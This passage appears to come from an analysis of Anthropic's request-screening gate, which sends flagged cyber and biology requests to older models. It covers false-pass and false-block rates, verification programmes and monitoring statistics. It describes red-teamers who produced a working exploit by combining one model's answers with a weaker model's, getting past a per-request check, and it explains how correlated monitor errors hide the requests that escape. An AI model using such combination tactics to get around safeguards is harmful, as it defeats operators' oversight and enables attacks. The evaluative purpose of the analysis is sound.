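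In four sessions, Trajectory Labs' testers produced a working exploit by combining Fable 5.1's answers with those of a less capable model, which supplied the critical steps. Anthropic's review found that the individual requests looked like defensive or educational work and that the policy allowed them, so the company did not count them as gate errors. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without help. Even so, a false-pass rate computed request by request does not capture harm that comes from combining answers.

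### Verified users and the position in November

By November, Anthropic was offering Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged cybersecurity requests in most of its apps fall back to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, both older than the company's current Opus 5.5.

Results from the system cards suggest why Anthropic would send flagged cybersecurity requests to an old model, Opus 4.8. In a test that asks for working attacks on a version of the Firefox browser, with safeguards off, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials, Opus 5 in 52.4% and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Switching from Mythos 5 to Opus 4.8 therefore lowers the success rate by about 90%, while switching to Opus 5 would lower it by only about 41%. In the terms of Chow's rule, much more harm would remain after suppression with Opus 5. However, a programmer whose harmless request sets off the gate also gets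 an answer from a model several releases old.

Many legitimate specialists can now get past the gate by proving who they are. At launch, Anthropic limited access without the cybersecurity safeguards to existing partners and planned to admit a small number of biologists. It now runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, which give approved teams access to several models with looser safeguards, including Mythos 5.2 for security work.

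Such checks can lower both error rates if few malicious users pass them. Anthropic's descriptions of the programmes omit how many applicants it rejects and how long approval takes, so the programmes' effect on either rate is unknown. The export controls also showed that an operator may know little about its ordinary users, since Anthropic could not establish even their nationality at short notice.

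A more restricted product can sometimes replace a check on each person. Claude Security, which Anthropic offers to all its large business customers, uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs for a human to review. Customers benefit from the model's skill at finding flaws but can't ask it for whatever they like.

The gate now appears to reduce performance only slightly on some scientific work. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a benchmark of research tasks for AI agents with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. That benchmark covers science broadly, so the gap could be larger in virology.

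### What operational data cannot show

Anthropic's published figures from use, such as the share of sessions with a fallback and the 85% reduction, all describe suppressed requests. The flag rate depends on three unknowns, the prevalence π, the false-pass rate p and the false-block rate b:

flag rate = π(1 − p) + (1 − π)b

Reviewing the flagged requests shows how many blocks were mistakes, but not how many prohibited requests got through. Suppose a gate flags 3,000 of a million requests, and reviewers find that 95 of the flagged requests were prohibited. About 2,905 blocks were then mistakes. The false-pass rate is 5% if 5 other prohibited requests got through and 90% if 855 did, and reviewers would see the same flagged requests either way.

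To tell them apart, the operator has to find prohibited requests among those the gate passed. Random checks work when many get through, but in the better case only about 5 in a million passed requests are prohibited, so reviewers would have to read about 600,000 passed requests to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Dual-use requests make the task harder, because a reviewer who reads only the text may not be able to tell who should have received an answer.

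A second detector can narrow the search for prohibited requests that the gate let through. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule is meant to help it find new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and a slower monitor could check such records later. Suppose that, in the same million requests, the monitor finds 60 that are prohibited, and the gate blocked 57 of them. If the two systems make independent errors, the gate catches about 95% of all prohibited requests.

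A disguise that gets a request past the gate may also get it past the monitor, in which case the two systems' errors are not independent. If another 200 prohibited requests had escaped both systems, the operator would still estimate a false-pass rate of 5%, but the true rate would be 68%.
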